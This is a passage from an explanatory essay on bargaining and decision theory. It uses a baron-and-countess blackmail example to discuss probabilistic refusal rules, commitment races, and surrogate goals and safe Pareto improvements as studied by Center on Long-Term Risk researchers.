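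The commenter who noticed this suggested refusing all further unfair offers after rejecting the first. Samin pointed out that someone could still exploit this by demanding $9 of $10 and proposing an even split if refused, which yields $7 on average if the other player accepts the first demand half the time. Samin's solution is to reject every opening offer from someone who might return with a better one, explain the probabilistic rule, and apply it only to a final offer. But people also improve their offers for honest reasons, for instance after finding that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The commenter saw no way to allow for this without also rewarding people who only pretend to have such reasons.

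A blackmailer can use the same method. Suppose the baron reveals the affair only after a second refusal, and the countess chooses at random each time he asks, paying with probability 10/11. She then refuses twice only once in 121 times, and his average payoff rises from 0 to about 9.1. To prevent this, she has to make one random choice and apply it to all his requests.

### The same argument for the baron

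So far, the baron has known the countess's rule before deciding whether to threaten her. Commenters on Armstrong's first post debated this order in 2010. One argued that whoever commits first wins, so if the baron makes a threat, the countess must not have committed beforehand.

Another commenter replied that the order doesn't matter for programs. A program's code already determines how it will respond to every situation, including other players' commitments, so announcing a commitment doesn't create a new one. A commenter with a similar view added that the countess can act as though she had bound herself earlier, as Yudkowsky and Soares later argued. Samin agrees, and argues that when a player learns of a threat need not influence the response.

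But the baron can reason in the same way. Whenever he wishes he had bound himself to the threat, he can act as though he had. In another online discussion, the author imagined a mayor who broadcasts his own hypnosis, which makes him unable to give in to blackmail. The local crime boss, expecting this, has himself hypnotised before the mayor takes office, so that he will blackmail even a mayor who cannot give in. A commenter answered that the two commitments are logically symmetrical, because the labels "blackmail" and "refuse" make no difference to an abstract decision problem. If only one player responds to the other's choice, the player who ignores the other has the advantage. If both respond by simulating each other, they may never finish, and if neither responds, they end up in conflict.

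*Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* draws the same conclusion about chicken. Every rational player knows that the first to commit wins, so it may be rational to commit to defecting in all such games. But if both players do this, both lose. A contest in which each player tries to bind himself before the other's choice can influence him is called a commitment race.

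Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, raised this objection to rules like Yudkowsky's. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) uses "Fair Policy" to mean committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy prevents conflict if everyone adopts it, or if the other player gives his best response to it. But a player who adopts it is deliberately not basing her policy on the other player's, and DiGiovanni asks why she should be confident that the other player won't do the same.

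Both players can reason correctly and still collide. Suppose the countess either always pays or always refuses, and neither player knows the other's policy. The thresholds found earlier imply that the blackmailer gains by threatening if he puts the probability of refusal below 1/11, and the countess gains by refusing if she puts the probability of a blind threat below 1/10. If each puts the chance of meeting a committed opponent at 5%, he threatens, she refuses, and both lose 100.

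Under Yudkowsky's rule, only about one in eleven of these encounters ends in exposure. But the rule also gives the baron less reason to refrain from threats, because threatening a countess who follows it leaves him almost no worse off on average. If he thinks there is any real chance that she always pays, he does better to threaten her. The rule may therefore make these encounters more common, even though it makes each one less harmful.

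### Why looking does not settle it

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why players may prefer not to read each other's programs, even though doing so might help them avoid conflict. Suppose the countess can read the baron's program before she chooses her own. If she does, she is probably looking for a way to avoid conflict, which suggests that she will accept his demand. He therefore has reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who has read it. Foreseeing this, she may prefer to choose her program without reading his and risk a conflict.

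She could instead choose blindly but write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two programs' demands conflict. The baron can respond by having his program demand more from any program with this feature. In both cases, she makes agreement more likely but will probably get a worse deal.

The players might still avoid conflict if each treated their own choice as determining the other's, as with the twins in functional decision theory. DiGiovanni replies that following the same decision theory is not enough. The players may still describe the problem differently, give weight to different evidence or approximate difficult calculations in different ways, so their choices may not match.

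The objection applies less to ordinary cooperation, because a baron who binds himself to defecting in the plain dilemma gets only 1 and so has no reason to ignore her policy. DiGiovanni distinguishes such collective action problems from bargaining problems, in which the players want different efficient outcomes (ones that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off). Conditional commitments can solve collective action problems, but in a bargaining problem each player may still insist on a different agreement. The randomising baron turns the plain dilemma into a bargaining problem.

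### What might favour the target

Some differences between threateners and targets might break the symmetry. One commenter on Samin's post thought that Yudkowsky's rule did not solve the problem by itself, and suggested that targets could cooperate with each other. Every countess benefits when other countesses refuse, because blackmail becomes less profitable, whereas a baron who carries out his threat as a warning takes the loss himself. But the commenter thought that other differences might favour threateners.

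*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that someone who gives in to extortion encourages others to extort her, while someone who makes a fair bargain encourages others to trade with her. It also notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, and that members of a mafia may gain respect by doing so. The essay says that such effects on reputation are likely to be bad for the threatener in most cases, but that this is far from clear.

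DiGiovanni also expects extreme demands to be uncommon. More kinds of player would accept a symmetrical demand, so it carries less risk. But some players may have values or beliefs that make the risk of conflict seem worthwhile, and DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to think that all capable agents will come to reason about bargaining in the same way.

Samin relies on the difference between agents and natural obstacles. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, because it did not land in the road to make him swerve. Another commenter objected that this gives people a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that someone who becomes a boulder because he expects others to swerve is still making a threat, and that the kind of agent Yudkowsky describes would not give in to him more often than the rule allows. The same applies to someone who sends a subordinate with no authority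 to negotiate, as companies do when they leave complaints to customer service staff.

This discourages a threatener who foresees the response. It does not help against one who has already committed to his threat because he expected a different response, perhaps with good reason, since most people do give in to some threats. For instance, a commenter argued that even a clever individual should not ignore the state's threat to punish crime, because the state gains by making an example of offenders. Samin replied that a society made up mostly of such people would overthrow a government that made unfair threats. But this depends on many people refusing together.

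A critic of decision theories like Yudkowsky's went further and argued that each of them loses to some opponent. In the critic's example, an agent plays the ultimatum game against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The agent does best to accept the remaining $1, so the critic concluded that the rock was more rational. Samin answered that under the probabilistic rule the rock gets slightly less than $5 on average, less than the agent would get from a fair opponent. (In that encounter the agent still does far worse than the rock, with an average of about $0.56.)

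Whether demanding $9 pays overall depends on whom the rock meets. Rocks get nothing from each other, so in a population of only rocks and people who follow the rule, the followers always do better. If the population also includes people who accept any offer, rocks do better than followers as long as there are fewer than about seven rocks for each person who accepts any offer.

The critic also argued that no decision theory can be rational in every problem, much as no program does best against every opponent. A defender thought this objection was no more damaging than pointing out that a particular lottery ticket would have won. An agent has to choose a policy for the opponents it expects to meet, and the players in a commitment race may expect different opponents.

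### Making executed threats less harmful

Players who cannot rule out collisions may be able to make them less destructive. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that each player list possible agreements in order, starting with the one that player thinks fair. Each later agreement is worse for both players, but the player who wrote the list loses more than the other. Two players whose ideas of fairness are not too far apart will find an agreement on their lists. Neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because each further concession on the other player's list leaves both worse off.

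*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives a reason not to take part in this procedure. A player who expects his opponent to back down may worry that the procedure will embolden her, since she no longer has to fear an open conflict. In that case, he prefers to keep the conflict dangerous. She could promise not to demand more than she would have if he had not taken part, but she would have to prove what that demand would have been.

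Another approach keeps the demands the same and changes what happens when they conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year. A player with a surrogate goal comes to care as much about preventing some harmless event as about preventing a real harm. The countess might learn to mind the baron burning his own money as much as exposure. If she pays just as readily to prevent it, he can threaten to burn the money instead, and if she refuses, her secret stays safe.

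To keep her rule effective, she has to choose a substitute that would harm the baron almost as much as revealing the affair, but slightly less, so that he prefers it. If carrying it out did him no harm, and she still paid with a probability of 10/11, each threat would bring him about 9.1 on average.

A surrogate goal is one way to achieve a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that makes the players better off however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the idea to decide which of two games a friend should pick for Alice and Bob when nobody knows which equilibrium they would reach. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that rely on promises an observer could check afterwards, such as a promise not to use a certain action. Just removing the bombs from the nuclear dilemma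 would not be a safe Pareto improvement, because a baron who expected the countess to give in would be worse off.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players replace a game with a symbolic version of it. The players first commit to what they will do for each pair of written moves, and then each writes down a move. In one version of chicken, the players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so nobody expects it.

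The players can use this neglected action to make every result at least as good for both.

| Written moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They really crash with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes, and the first pays 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes, and the first pays 5 |
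| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes, and the first pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' choices among the written moves are strategically the same as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will play in the same way. If the fair outcome is for both players to swerve, then under Yudkowsky's rule a player in either version should give in to a committed opponent with a probability just under 6/7. But the average payoff from following the rule rises from about −0.4 to about 2.3.

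The method does not always work. In the blackmail game, suppose the baron chooses whether to threaten and the countess chooses whether she would pay. The outcomes (0, 0) and (10, −10) both have the highest possible total, so neither can be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. The baron's payoffs of 0 and 10 must therefore stay the same. To preserve the strategic choices, his new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones, and such a function that leaves two different values unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including his −100. The countess's payoffs are fixed for the same reason. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem, payments between them cannot make the threat less harmful.

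In the nuclear dilemma, suppose the baron chooses between copying and nuclear blackmail, and the countess chooses whether she would yield. Only (3, 3) now has the highest total payoff. The lovers can leave his payoffs unchanged and move each of hers a third of the way towards 3. When she yields, both cooperate and she pays him 2, which gives (5, 1) instead of (5, 0). When she refuses, she gets about −66 instead of −100. The baron neither gains nor loses by agreeing.

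An outsider can help even in the blackmail game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that players sell a security that pays its holder when they reach a bad outcome. The baron and the countess could agree that if he threatens and she refuses, he will keep the affair secret and each will pay 100 to the holder. A buyer who puts the chance of this at 1% would pay up to 2 for the security. If the lovers split the price, each is better off by 1 whatever happens. This assumes they can express all their losses in money. They must also sell the security before making any other commitment, because otherwise they could raise its price by making a collision more likely. Finally, they must not learn the price until they have played.

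All these arrangements depend on how the players expect each other to react. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes programs that guarantee each player at least the payoff of their least preferred agreement. In the blackmail game, that is 0 for the baron and −10 for the countess. If they received exactly these payoffs when she refused a threat, she would lose no more by refusing than by paying, but he would lose nothing by threatening and so have no reason to leave her alone.

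DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them may bind themselves in ways that rule out such improvements or remove other players' reasons to agree to them. The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on random two-player games, the symbolic games produced improvements much more often if the players could pay each other. But payments also gave the players more ways to divide the gains, which made choosing an improvement a harder bargaining problem.
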